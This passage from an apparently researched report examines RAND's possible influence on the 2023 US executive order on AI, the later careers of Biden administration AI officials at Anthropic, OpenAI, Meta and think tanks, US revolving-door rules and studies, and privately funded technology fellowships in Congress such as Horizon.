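| Make developers of the largest models protect them from theft and leaks | Required developers to report the protections they had | Loose |
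| Put the largest models through independent assessment, and possibly hold back unsafe ones | Required developers to report results of safety tests | Absent |
| Create a legal safe harbour for sharing safety and security problems | No equivalent | Absent |
| Make sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that produce it check their customers | Encouraged customer screening, with pressure through research funding | Loose |
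| Require screening of synthetic DNA above a set length, with an up-to-date screening system | Set up a screening framework, with pressure through research funding | Close |

The clearest match is the reporting requirement for computing clusters. Alstott wanted the government to know about clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips, and the order required owners to disclose the existence, location and computing power of large clusters. Measured in Nvidia H100s, the leading chip at the time, the order's threshold was about ten times higher than Alstott's example. It applied to clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training.

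The order only partly followed the rest of his first recommendation. He wanted "know-your-customer" checks, like those banks carry out, on anyone running a computation big enough to train a powerful model. Section 4 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for foreign customers only. It did not require cluster owners to have adequate cybersecurity.

In his testimony, Alstott suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for model security requirements, the same figure the order used. But he wanted developers to maintain responsible security. The order only required them to report their security measures to the government, so a company with weak protections could have complied by describing them accurately.

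Alstott's third recommendation was the closest to a licensing scheme. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, with risk assessments before training, tests during it and a safety review before release. Under his proposal, the government could stop work on an unsafe model until its developer fixed the problems. Section 4 of the order did not give the government that power. It required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether AI could help with nuclear, biological and other threats, but it did not require companies to submit their models. Someone who gives more weight to the reporting of test results might still see a loose match between the recommendation and the order.

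Alstott's fourth recommendation was to let companies and public bodies share safety problems without fear of the consequences. Section 4 of the order set up an advisory board on AI safety and security but created no protected channel for reporting problems. Cruz's claim about all six recommendations is therefore wrong, even on a generous reading.

The order followed the two recommendations on synthetic DNA more closely. Section 4 called for ways to identify dangerous sequences as knowledge changed, secure handling of the databases that list them, and stress tests of the screening systems. This was close to Alstott's proposal for a "continuously updated" mechanism. He had also suggested screening fragments of more than 50 base pairs, but the order set no minimum length. Customer checks were only one element of the order's screening framework. The framework was voluntary for sellers, but agencies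 that fund life-science research were to require their grantees to buy from companies that followed it.

The government mostly took up Alstott's proposals that would give it more information about AI development. It left out those that would have let it stop a company, including licensing, the proposal most often used to link RAND with protecting big AI companies from competition. A president has limited power to create a licensing scheme without Congress, so the omission may reflect the law more than the White House's opinion of the idea.

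### Which ideas came before RAND's proposals?

The checks on foreign cloud customers go back to an order President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office. It addressed foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75* that his new measures built on the emergency behind that order. His main addition was the reporting of foreign customers who trained large AI models. Alstott's know-your-customer proposal may have encouraged that addition, but the general approach was older.

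The idea of screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences had an even longer history in Washington, and RAND did not introduce it. The health department first published voluntary guidance for DNA sellers in 2010, and section 4 told OSTP to draw on existing government guidance where appropriate. RAND could still have influenced how the new framework worked, or persuaded officials to put it in an order about AI.

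Nevo made a similar argument about protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to get the model itself. He told VentureBeat that this was already in AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, months before RAND published its report on the subject. The companies made those commitments in July 2023, which was also before Alstott's September testimony. But by July, Alstott had been circulating a plan to limit the spread of advanced AI for at least three months, and Matheny had testified to Congress several times. The published report therefore can't have been the source of the idea, but earlier advice from the same people could have been.

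Licensing also had supporters outside RAND. OpenAI's Sam Altman urged Congress to adopt it, and Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included it in a legislative framework. Anthropic was the company with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, but its co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked to him like "picking winners". Alstott was promoting licensing, his main idea, at the time.

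That leaves cluster reporting and the figure of 10²⁶ as the best candidates for RAND's own contributions, as neither was part of Trump's 2021 order or the companies' commitments. It is unclear who first proposed the figure. The match could be a coincidence, since anyone who wanted a round number above the existing models could have chosen it. White House officials could also have given the figure to Alstott, if he was already advising them when he testified. Still, some connection is likely, because the same number appeared twice in six weeks and RAND has admitted that it gave technical help.

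### Why did the House Science Committee write to NIST?

The order gave NIST a lot of new work, and the agency was short of money and staff. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee complained to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about how the agency planned to pay outside groups for AI safety research. The six included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they were worried about the transparency of funding through the new AI Safety Institute.

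The dispute had started six weeks earlier. Lucas's spokeswoman, Heather Vaughan, told Politico that NIST staff had briefed the committee on 2 November, three days after Biden signed the order. The staff said the agency intended to give research grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public listening session that month or at another briefing for congressional staff in December.

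The letter did not name the two groups. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified one as RAND, citing two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company. Vaughan would not confirm it, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership. The letter's footnotes offer some indirect support for that identification, because they cite a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research without academic peer review.

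The lawmakers objected on scientific as well as procedural grounds. They wrote that outside work on AI safety often gave no evidence for its claims, and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. They told NIST to hold anyone it funded to the usual federal standards. NIST answered that it was exploring a competitive process and had made "no determinations". That reply is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's account of the November briefing, unless NIST had changed its plans in between.

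The committee had heard from RAND directly in June, when Matheny testified at its AI hearing alongside Murdick and the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury, according to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*. Chowdhury welcomed the December letter and told Politico that some people were presenting ideological positions on AI in scientific language.

Members of both parties in Congress still supported the AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported that two Republican and two Democratic senators asked for $10 million in January 2024 to set it up. Three signers of the letter to NIST backed a similar request the next month. Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led it, and Lofgren joined, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Tech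 Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* recorded that the Science Committee later approved a bill to establish a centre for evaluating the safety and reliability of AI. The committee's members seem to have wanted the government to test AI, but not to choose its research partners privately.

### Did RAND originate policy or give technical help?

If White House officials had already decided that companies should report very large training runs, and asked RAND where to set the threshold, RAND's advice would have been technical help, even if the number mattered a great deal. If Alstott had persuaded them that they needed a reporting rule, he would have originated policy. Written drafts do not show which of these happened, because a drafter may be filling in details for officials or giving them a new idea.

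RAND told Fox News that policymakers had asked for its work, which would make it technical help. Such requests are normal for an organisation that runs four federally funded research centres. But it matters who asked, because Matheny and Alstott still had former colleagues in the White House, including Ben Buchanan. If those colleagues asked for the advice, they probably knew what sort of advice they would get. No public evidence shows that Buchanan or anyone else made the request for that reason.

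In a 2017 speech to an effective altruism forum, quoted by Fox News, Matheny said that even fairly junior government posts could "wield incredible influence". He also recommended working from outside government, through think tanks and government contractors; RAND is both. The speech is good evidence that he wanted people who shared his concerns to affect policy, though RAND's spokesperson described his interest as encouraging talented young people to enter public service. It cannot show that they influenced any particular clause of the 2023 order.

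Fox News also argued that the order "mirrored many effective altruist goals", citing the order's statement that getting the benefits of AI requires reducing its risks. This is weak evidence, since almost anyone who favours some AI regulation would agree with that statement. The cluster rule and the 10²⁶ threshold are stronger evidence because few people would have come up with them independently.

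White House staff also worked on the order. According to The Washington Times (2024), Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, called his colleague Elizabeth Kelly a "driving force" behind it. He was announcing her appointment to run the AI Safety Institute, so his praise was probably somewhat generous, and he did not say which provisions she had worked on. But her role makes it unlikely that RAND was in charge of the whole order.

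Some of the order's ideas also reappeared under Trump, who revoked it and issued his own order on advanced AI in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that certain tasks in the two orders were similar, and that Trump's expanded voluntary oversight of frontier models without requiring licences. Many other people had taken up these ideas by then, so the similarity is weak evidence of who had them first. But it suggests that an administration could want them without sharing Matheny's outlook or his funders.

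RAND very probably influenced the technical content of section 4, and Politico's reporting suggests that RAND staff wrote some of the text. The evidence that RAND gave the White House its main goals is much weaker. Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's role and name everyone there who had advised on the order, with a deadline of 27 September 2024. He also asked about RAND's meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). Dated drafts from RAND and the White House would be the most useful evidence, because they could show where the cluster rule and the 10²⁶ threshold first appeared.

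## Where did the Biden administration's AI officials go next?

Where Biden's AI staff went depends on which staff are counted. Matheny and Alstott moved to RAND well before the administration ended. Many of their colleagues left around January 2025, and several of the most senior people on AI went to Anthropic. OpenAI hired more former Biden officials overall, though its best-known recruits came from defence and chip-manufacturing posts. People who had worked on AI policy mostly went to universities and think tanks.

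The table lists the moves that come up most in the argument. Many of the company hires appear in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), a newsletter from the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group. It does not give hiring dates, so "by August 2026" means only that the person had moved by the time the newsletter came out.

| Official | Post under Biden | Later post | Date |
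|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the AI Safety Institute | Anthropic, head of beneficial deployments | March 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | NSC coordinator for technology and national security | Anthropic, head of national security policy | By mid-2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser for AI | Johns Hopkins University professor and adviser to Anthropic | Adviser by mid-2025 |
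| Benjamin Della Rocca | NSC staff | Anthropic | By August 2026 |
| Kristine Lee | NSC staff | Anthropic | By August 2026 |
| Joel Meyer | Senior posts at Homeland Security | Anthropic, head of work with civilian federal agencies | By August 2026 |
| Katrina Mulligan | Senior Defense Department official for special operations | OpenAI, head of national security partnerships with government | By August 2026 |
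| Sasha Baker | Defense Department and NSC | OpenAI, national security policy | By August 2026 |
| Morgan Dwyer | Commerce Department's CHIPS office | OpenAI | By August 2026 |
| Benjamin Schwartz | Head of national security at the CHIPS office | OpenAI | By August 2026 |
| Molly Montgomery | State Department, European affairs | Meta, director of public policy | By August 2026 |
| Alicia Romano | State Department and NSC | Meta, public policy | By August 2026 |
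| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute | Brookings Institution, director of its AI initiative | Announced January 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute | Adviser to the renamed institute and OpenAI Foundation board member | Joined the board in September 2026 |

### The moves to Anthropic

Kelly's move to Anthropic raises the most obvious question, because she had overseen her institute's testing agreement with the company. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she left the institute on 5 February 2025, when its direction under Trump was still unclear. She joined Anthropic in March, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, so the gap was less than eight weeks.

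The gap is short enough that it is fair to ask when she and the company began talking, but that is not publicly known. There is also no sign that the institute treated Anthropic leniently. Her new job is also quite different from her old one. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes it as working to ensure that AI benefits all humanity. That does not sound like lobbying, but the description is too vague to rule out contact with officials.

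Chhabra's new job covers much the same subject as his old one. He led the development of US export control policy at the NSC from 2021 to 2025, according to the Aspen Security Forum. He now runs national security policy for a company that has publicly urged the government to keep such controls. He is also a visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026).

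Anthropic more likely hired the former official because he was an expert who already agreed with it than to reward him for the policy. The main chip restrictions came too early for a reward to be likely. His knowledge is still valuable to the company, since he knows how the rules came about and who in the government and in allied countries cares about them.

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists Buchanan as an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins, so he did not return to Georgetown, which had lent him to the White House. He did not take a staff job at Anthropic. The evidence that he advises the company comes from the Daily Beast item, a jokey political column that does not include his duties or pay. The column carelessly described Kelly as joining from the White House, omitting her year at the institute. Its claim about Buchanan is plausible, but it is weak evidence for any argument about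 how much he stood to gain.

Less is public about the others. Della Rocca and Lee had been on the NSC staff. Meyer had held several senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, where he set up its first AI task force. His new job involves selling to or working with civilian agencies. The Daily Beast also named Benjamin Merkel, who was Biden's Senate liaison in the administration's last year and became a legislative analyst at Anthropic. His experience with Congress was presumably more useful to the company than any knowledge of AI.

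### The hires at OpenAI and Meta

Dwyer and Schwartz came from the office that handed out subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law meant to bring semiconductor manufacturing back to the United States. Dwyer had directed the construction of the office's $39 billion investment portfolio. Both jobs required a close knowledge of the chip industry, which OpenAI depends on for its computing power, though neither involved writing rules for AI models. Mulligan and Baker brought defence experience to OpenAI, which wants government contracts.

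Meta's recruits had less to do with AI policy. All nine former officials that the Revolving Door Project found there came from the State Department or the White House. Montgomery had worked on relations with Europe, where Meta faces some of its toughest regulators. Steven Schram, who had also held several posts at the State Department, manages a child safety project. These look like the hires any large technology company would make after a change of government, and they are weak evidence about Meta's interest in AI rules.

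### The universities, think tanks and nonprofits

Tabassi, the AI Safety Institute's technology chief, had spent more than 25 years in the civil service under both parties. Brookings (2025) announced on 30 January 2025 that she would run its programme on AI and emerging technology. She and Kelly left the same small leadership team at about the same time, but Tabassi joined a think tank.

One senior Commerce Department official joined an AI safety organisation. Jeremy Pelter became chief operating officer of the Frontier Security Institute, a new arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Pelter had been a civil servant for nearly two decades and was acting commerce secretary only in the weeks between Raimondo's departure and the arrival of Trump's commerce secretary, so it would be misleading to call him a Biden political ally.

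Raimondo now helps lead RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining for workers whose jobs AI may replace. Anthropic and OpenAI are partners, according to the Revolving Door Project. Other former officials are preparing for the next Democratic administration. In July 2026 Alex Roark, who had worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden, started the American Innovation Policy Forum to develop centre-left AI policy before the 2028 election. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* reported that former senior officials would advise it and that its fellows would brief lawmakers.

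### Did Paul Christiano leave the government?

Christiano was technical lead at the AI Safety Institute and kept that role after the Trump administration renamed it. On his website, he now describes himself as one of its technical advisers and executive director of the Alignment Research Center.

In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's commercial arm and owns a large stake in it. He also joined the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, and he attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He therefore advises a government body that tests frontier models while helping to govern a company that makes them.

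The foundation said he would stay out of all government matters related to OpenAI, and out of all model evaluations. The law largely requires the first recusal, because the conflict-of-interest statute covers the finances of any organisation that an official serves as a director, as well as those of an employer. The second goes further by keeping him away from tests of OpenAI's competitors, where he might see their secrets or affect their reputations. But it also means the government can no longer use one of its most experienced testers for testing. He could still give general advice on safety standards that would affect OpenAI along with everyone else.

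In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI could very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge the company by behaviour that outsiders can verify. The statement is poor evidence that OpenAI bought his good opinion. People who distrust the safety movement may still take it as proof of what worries them, since he has carried the same beliefs from a nonprofit into government and then into a company.

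### What does the count of over 100 officials include?

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, first published on 3 August 2026, is the largest public count. By 12 August it listed more than 100 former senior officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. More than half of those listed work outside these three companies.

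The group searched for people who had worked in Biden's executive branch and were now employees or board members of AI companies. It judged seniority by their titles and the scope of their work, then checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. It left out firms that merely use AI products. Even so, its idea of the industry is wide and takes in nine kinds of organisation:

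- the largest cloud computing companies
- developers of AI products, such as chatbots
- developers of AI for defence
- makers of AI hardware
- trade and lobbying groups
- consulting firms that focus on AI or have clients in the industry
- AI startups
- venture capital and other investment firms that are prominent backers of AI startups
- holding companies with a strong AI focus

This list is useful for counting the former officials who have a financial interest in the industry's success, but much less useful for learning what happened to the people who made AI policy. A former diplomat at an investment firm counts the same as the former director of the AI Safety Institute, although only the director dealt with frontier models in government.

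Not everyone who served under Biden was his political appointee. James Baker ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term threats, from 2015 to 2025, under Obama, Trump and Biden. Defense One (2026) reported that he joined Anthropic as "strategist-in-residence" in May 2026. The Revolving Door Project's method considers seniority and is not limited to political appointees, so it could count someone like Baker. The group acknowledges that some non-political officials might have stayed in government if the Trump administration had not pushed them out.

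The method may also miss people. It covers employees and board members, but it is unclear whether it includes outside advisers such as Buchanan or the members of Anthropic's advisory council on national security. According to ExecutiveBiz, the council's first members included Christopher Fonzone, a former assistant attorney general, and Dave Luber, a former director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. The newsletter's numbers are also inconsistent for Palantir, a defence and data contractor. The heading lists three former officials there, but the text below it gives the number as two and names two.

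The more serious limitation is that the search started from the AI industry, so it could only identify officials who went there. It doesn't show how many went into banking, law or medicine, or whether AI companies hired an unusual number of officials for firms growing so quickly. It also gives no evidence that anyone on the list favoured a future employer while in office.

### How does the answer change with the denominator?

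David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, claimed in March 2026 that Biden's AI staffers had gone to Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over" (reported in MRC Free Speech America, 2026). According to the Revolving Door Project's list of officials, Anthropic had hired 14 of them, at most 14 percent of the total, and OpenAI had hired about 1.5 times as many.

Those officials were a small part of the administration. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, so as a rough guide, 100 people would be 2.5 percent of them. The share is higher among senior appointees, because many of the posts are junior, but lower after accounting for turnover over four years and the career officials on the list. The great majority of people who worked for Biden did not go into AI.

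The pattern is different for AI policy staff alone. Pirate Wires looked at 35 of them, along with 10 people from a Defense Department office, and found that most of Biden's top AI alumni had taken jobs at universities and think tanks, while some had gone into the AI industry. If "most" applies to the 35, at least 18 were at universities or think tanks and at most 17 could have been at AI companies. If Pirate Wires included all six people in the table with ties to Anthropic, they would make up 17 percent of the 35.

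But a count of that group doesn't show how senior the people Anthropic attracted were. Kelly ran the government's main AI testing body, Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the NSC and Buchanan coordinated the administration's work on AI. No other company is known to have attracted three people of that rank in AI policy. Sacks was wrong if he meant most of Biden's AI staff, but he had a point about several of the most senior officials.

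Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. AI companies pursued them less eagerly than they pursued NSC staff, which makes sense because chief AI officers manage how an agency uses AI and have little say over the rules for companies.

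Company size also matters. Meta had more than 70,000 employees at the end of 2025, so its nine former officials are fewer than one in 7,700. Anthropic is far smaller. Even if it had grown to 10,000 employees, its 14 former officials would be about one in 700, roughly eleven times Meta's rate. Anthropic's rate is also higher than OpenAI's if OpenAI, which has 22 former officials, has more than about 1.6 times as many employees as Anthropic.

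Total staff may be the wrong comparison, though, since it includes engineers, and most of these former officials do policy or government work. Lobbying budgets are a closer measure of that work, and comparing hires with them reverses the order. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to the Revolving Door Project. That is about four former officials per million dollars at Anthropic and ten at OpenAI. Anthropic spent more on lobbying but had hired fewer of Biden's officials, so the number of hires is a poor guide to how hard a company is lobbying.

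### What may former officials do for an AI company?

Federal law allows officials to leave government to work for an AI company, but restricts what they may then say to the government on the company's behalf. The main rules are in section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, and breaking them is a crime.

The longest restriction permanently bars former officials from trying to influence the government for someone else on a specific matter involving particular parties, such as a contract, licence application or investigation, if they worked on it personally and substantially. A two-year version covers such matters that were pending under their responsibility in their last year, even if they did no work on them. Kelly, for example, could probably never represent Anthropic to the government over the testing agreement that her institute signed with the company.

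General policy, such as a regulation or a bill, usually falls outside the permanent ban because it has no particular parties. An official who spent four years writing export controls can therefore argue about export controls for a new employer without breaking the ban. This is a large gap for AI policy, since most of the White House's AI work was general policy.

For one year after leaving, senior officials also may not contact their former agency on behalf of someone else to seek any official action. The law treats the whole Executive Office of the President as one agency, so the ban on a former senior NSC official covers OSTP too. The highest officials, such as cabinet secretaries, face a two-year ban that also covers contact with senior political appointees across the government. For a senior official who left in January 2025, the one-year ban ended in January 2026.

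Even during that year, a former NSC official could lobby Congress or a department where they had not worked. They could also advise colleagues at the company on whom to approach and what to say, because the ban applies to contacts with the government and generally not to work behind the scenes. In 2017, Congress set a stricter rule for the most senior Defense Department officials, barring them from lobbying activities aimed at the department, including preparation and planning, for one or two years after they left office.

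Former officials may still give an agency purely scientific or technological information if they follow its procedures, so a company's safety researcher could explain a test result to former colleagues. The one-year ban also exempts people speaking for the university that employs them, so Buchanan could have approached the White House on behalf of Johns Hopkins but not Anthropic.

Biden set stricter limits for his political appointees through an executive order in January 2021, which required them to sign an ethics pledge. They promised not to lobby senior executive branch officials for two years after leaving, or until the end of the administration if that came later. The pledge also extended the one-year ban to two years and limited some of the behind-the-scenes help that the statute allows. The criminal statute still applies, but Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so it is doubtful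 that anyone could still enforce the pledge.

Conflicts can also arise before an official leaves. An official negotiating for a job must stay out of particular matters that would affect the prospective employer's finances, just as if they already worked there. Those who file public financial disclosures must also notify their ethics office of these negotiations. The government does not routinely publish these notices, so outsiders generally cannot check when the talks began.

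Lobbying records do not supply the missing details. A company has to register an employee as a lobbyist only if that person makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months. A head of policy who occasionally meets officials but spends most of the week writing strategy may never appear in the register.

### What does research on revolving-door lobbyists measure?

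The best-known study is *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen. They studied whether clients pay former congressional staff for their expertise or their contacts. That is hard to tell from pay alone, because a good staffer tends to have both.

"Revolving Door Lobbyists" separates the value of contacts from the value of expertise by examining what happened when a lobbyist's former boss left Congress. The lobbyist knew as much about policy as before but had lost a powerful contact. The revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a senator fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year. The fall was immediate and lasting, which is hard to explain unless clients had been paying for access.

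A second study, *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014) by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, supports the same conclusion. It found that when a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists with ties to that politician tended to switch to the new committee's issues, following the person more than the subject. Expertise in an issue raised lobbyists' earnings, but connections raised them considerably more.

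Neither result applies easily to Biden's AI officials. The 2012 study covered former congressional staff whose clients paid for lobbying, so the economists could measure what the clients paid. Chhabra and Kelly came from the executive branch and draw a salary for jobs that may involve little lobbying. Outsiders can't see how much of that salary pays for contacts.

The study's reasoning also counts against the view that the companies were mainly buying access. Biden and his cabinet left office in January 2025, so most of his staff's connections had already lost much of their value when Anthropic hired Kelly and Chhabra. A company that only wanted access to the White House in 2025 would have done better to hire Republicans. Anthropic may have wanted expertise, or contacts among career officials, congressional Democrats and foreign governments. It may also have wanted people who could be influential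 again after the 2028 election.

For technical staff, studies of what officials did before they left are more relevant. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, which suggests that the hope of a job can bias even fairly technical decisions. By contrast, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues found that the prospect of private jobs generally made lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission tougher, perhaps because winning cases showed off their skill, though there were signs of leniency in some cases.

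The patent study could detect favouritism because examiners make thousands of similar decisions, some about future employers and some about other firms. The AI Safety Institute did not approve or reject models, so a researcher would have very few decisions to compare, even with full access to its files. Such statistics are unlikely to settle whether the prospect of a job affected anyone's work there. The dates on which officials began talking to their future employers would be better evidence.

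## How do privately funded technology fellowships place staff in Congress?

Private donors also pay for technical specialists to work in Congress, where few offices have anyone with technical training. Many of these specialists come through three programmes: the Horizon Institute for Public Service, TechCongress and the much older fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). All three teach their recruits how Congress works, then leave them to find an office willing to take them. The programmes have different funders, and Horizon has by far the closest ties to Open Philanthropy.

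### Why does Congress use outside fellows?

A House member may employ no more than 18 permanent staff, many of whom deal with constituents or the press. The few who handle legislation each cover several subjects. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, an article for the news site Transformer, that no House member appeared to have anyone on their personal staff working only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire what looked like the first, a fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin was describing only people whom members recruit themselves, so an outside programme may already have placed someone who works only on AI in a House office.

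Committee staff have most of the technical knowledge in Congress. They write briefings, which aides in members' own offices adapt to the member's priorities. The majority party hires most of these experts, so a committee can lose much of its expertise when control changes. Democrats won the House in November 2026 and will choose most of its committee experts from January. A member who does not sit on the relevant committees has less help to begin with, and none of the congressman's committees handles the main AI bills.

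Congress had its own technology researchers at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it set up in 1974 and closed in 1995 under the Republican speaker Newt Gingrich. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), Max Moran of the Revolving Door Project argues for rebuilding it. He points out that six of the largest technology companies employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. He probably overstates how little independent advice is left, since the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service still study technology for Congress. But their analysts serve both parties and have to stay neutral, so they cannot help one member get a bill passed.

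Low pay and slow hiring make the shortage worse, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page recommending Horizon to donors. The page says that less than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go into government. That figure is only a rough sign of the problem in Congress, where most jobs do not require a doctorate. Senator Cruz, one of the sharpest critics of staff with ties to Open Philanthropy, agrees that there is a shortage. The page quotes him as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

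Congress has made some attempts to find technical staff itself. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021), TechCongress's director told members that offices were hiring technologists, including former fellows. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, had also written a new fellowship into a defence bill. The Defense Department and Congress run it jointly on TechCongress's model, so Congress need not rely only on private donors for such staff.

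### How does the Horizon fellowship work?

Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot got the idea for the fellowship at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, where he studied the AI workforce and helped with recruitment. He had earlier spent a few months at OpenAI as a contractor. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that many applicants to CSET knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. The fellowship gives such people some training and a first policy job, at no cost to the office that takes them.

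Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reproduces Horizon's call for applications to its 2027 group, which closed on 30 August 2026. Candidates answer written questions, supply references, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. Horizon looks for knowledge of AI, biotechnology or another new technology, and does not ask for policy experience. It planned to make most offers by the end of November.

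Horizon has three levels of fellow and places them in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years' work experience and no PhD, can go only to think tanks, so the people Horizon sends to Congress are mostly specialists with a doctorate or several years' work experience. The senior level, new for 2027, is for people with about 12 years' experience, including time in leadership.

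Training runs from January to March. According to Rutgers University, it is part-time and online and lasts ten weeks. Fellows learn how the federal government works and how to write memos and analyse policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.

In April and May the fellows look for a host office. They decide where to apply, while Horizon introduces them to offices, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most fellows get more than one offer, and almost all find a place. Each office chooses its own fellows, so Horizon cannot assign someone to a particular senator, though its introductions could affect where fellows end up.

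Horizon starts paying a full-time salary when the placement begins, usually in the summer. The base is $130,000 a year for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. They also get $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The base has since risen by nearly a quarter, which may attract more such people.

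A placement in Congress lasts 12 months, and Horizon may renew it for a second year. The host office supervises fellows and assigns their work. Fellows can also divide the two years between Congress and a think tank or an agency.

Horizon says over 90 percent of its former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge gave a figure of 100 percent when there were fewer former fellows. Neither figure shows how many stayed in Congress, and "policy" can include jobs outside government. When a congressional office hires a fellow, Horizon's funding ends and public money pays the salary. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellowships were too small to be a long-term solution and that government needed this expertise permanently.

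### Who pays for Horizon?

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for that year's group of the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. The money went to fellows, some of their hosts and the costs of running the programme. Zwetsloot ran it, and said that he did so independently and that Open Philanthropy was "really hands-off". Critics describe the grant as Horizon's seed grant, but it paid for Open Philanthropy's own fellowship, which Horizon then took over as a separate nonprofit. Of the 15 fellows in 2022, ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate.

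A much larger gift followed from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists it as $11,837,990 in 2023, the year critics usually give. Horizon's own filings suggest that the gift arrived in 2022. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of those filings, reports income of $11,937,990 in 2022 and only $4.4 million in 2023, too little to include the gift. The 2022 total also exactly equals the Good Ventures gift plus $100,000 that Grantable lists from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Practically all of Horizon's first-year income therefore seems to have come from Open Philanthropy and its main funders.

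Horizon has since found other donors. Its revenue from 2022 to 2024 was about $29.4 million, of which the Good Ventures gift made up 40 percent. Grantable lists nothing from Good Ventures in 2024, when Horizon took in $13.1 million. About $11.2 million of that, or 86 percent, came through three charities that manage donor-advised funds: National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy. These charities make grants on their donors' advice, and the filings name the charity but not the donor. Outsiders therefore cannot identify the people behind most of Horizon's 2024 revenue, or tell whether they share Open Philanthropy's views.

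The donors Grantable does name for 2024 gave much less. The Guardian of Angels Foundation gave $125,000, and Giving What We Can, an effective altruism group, gave $104,741. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation gave $75,000, and the Maurice Amado Foundation gave $15,000. The Chronicle also listed the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as a supporter in 2023.

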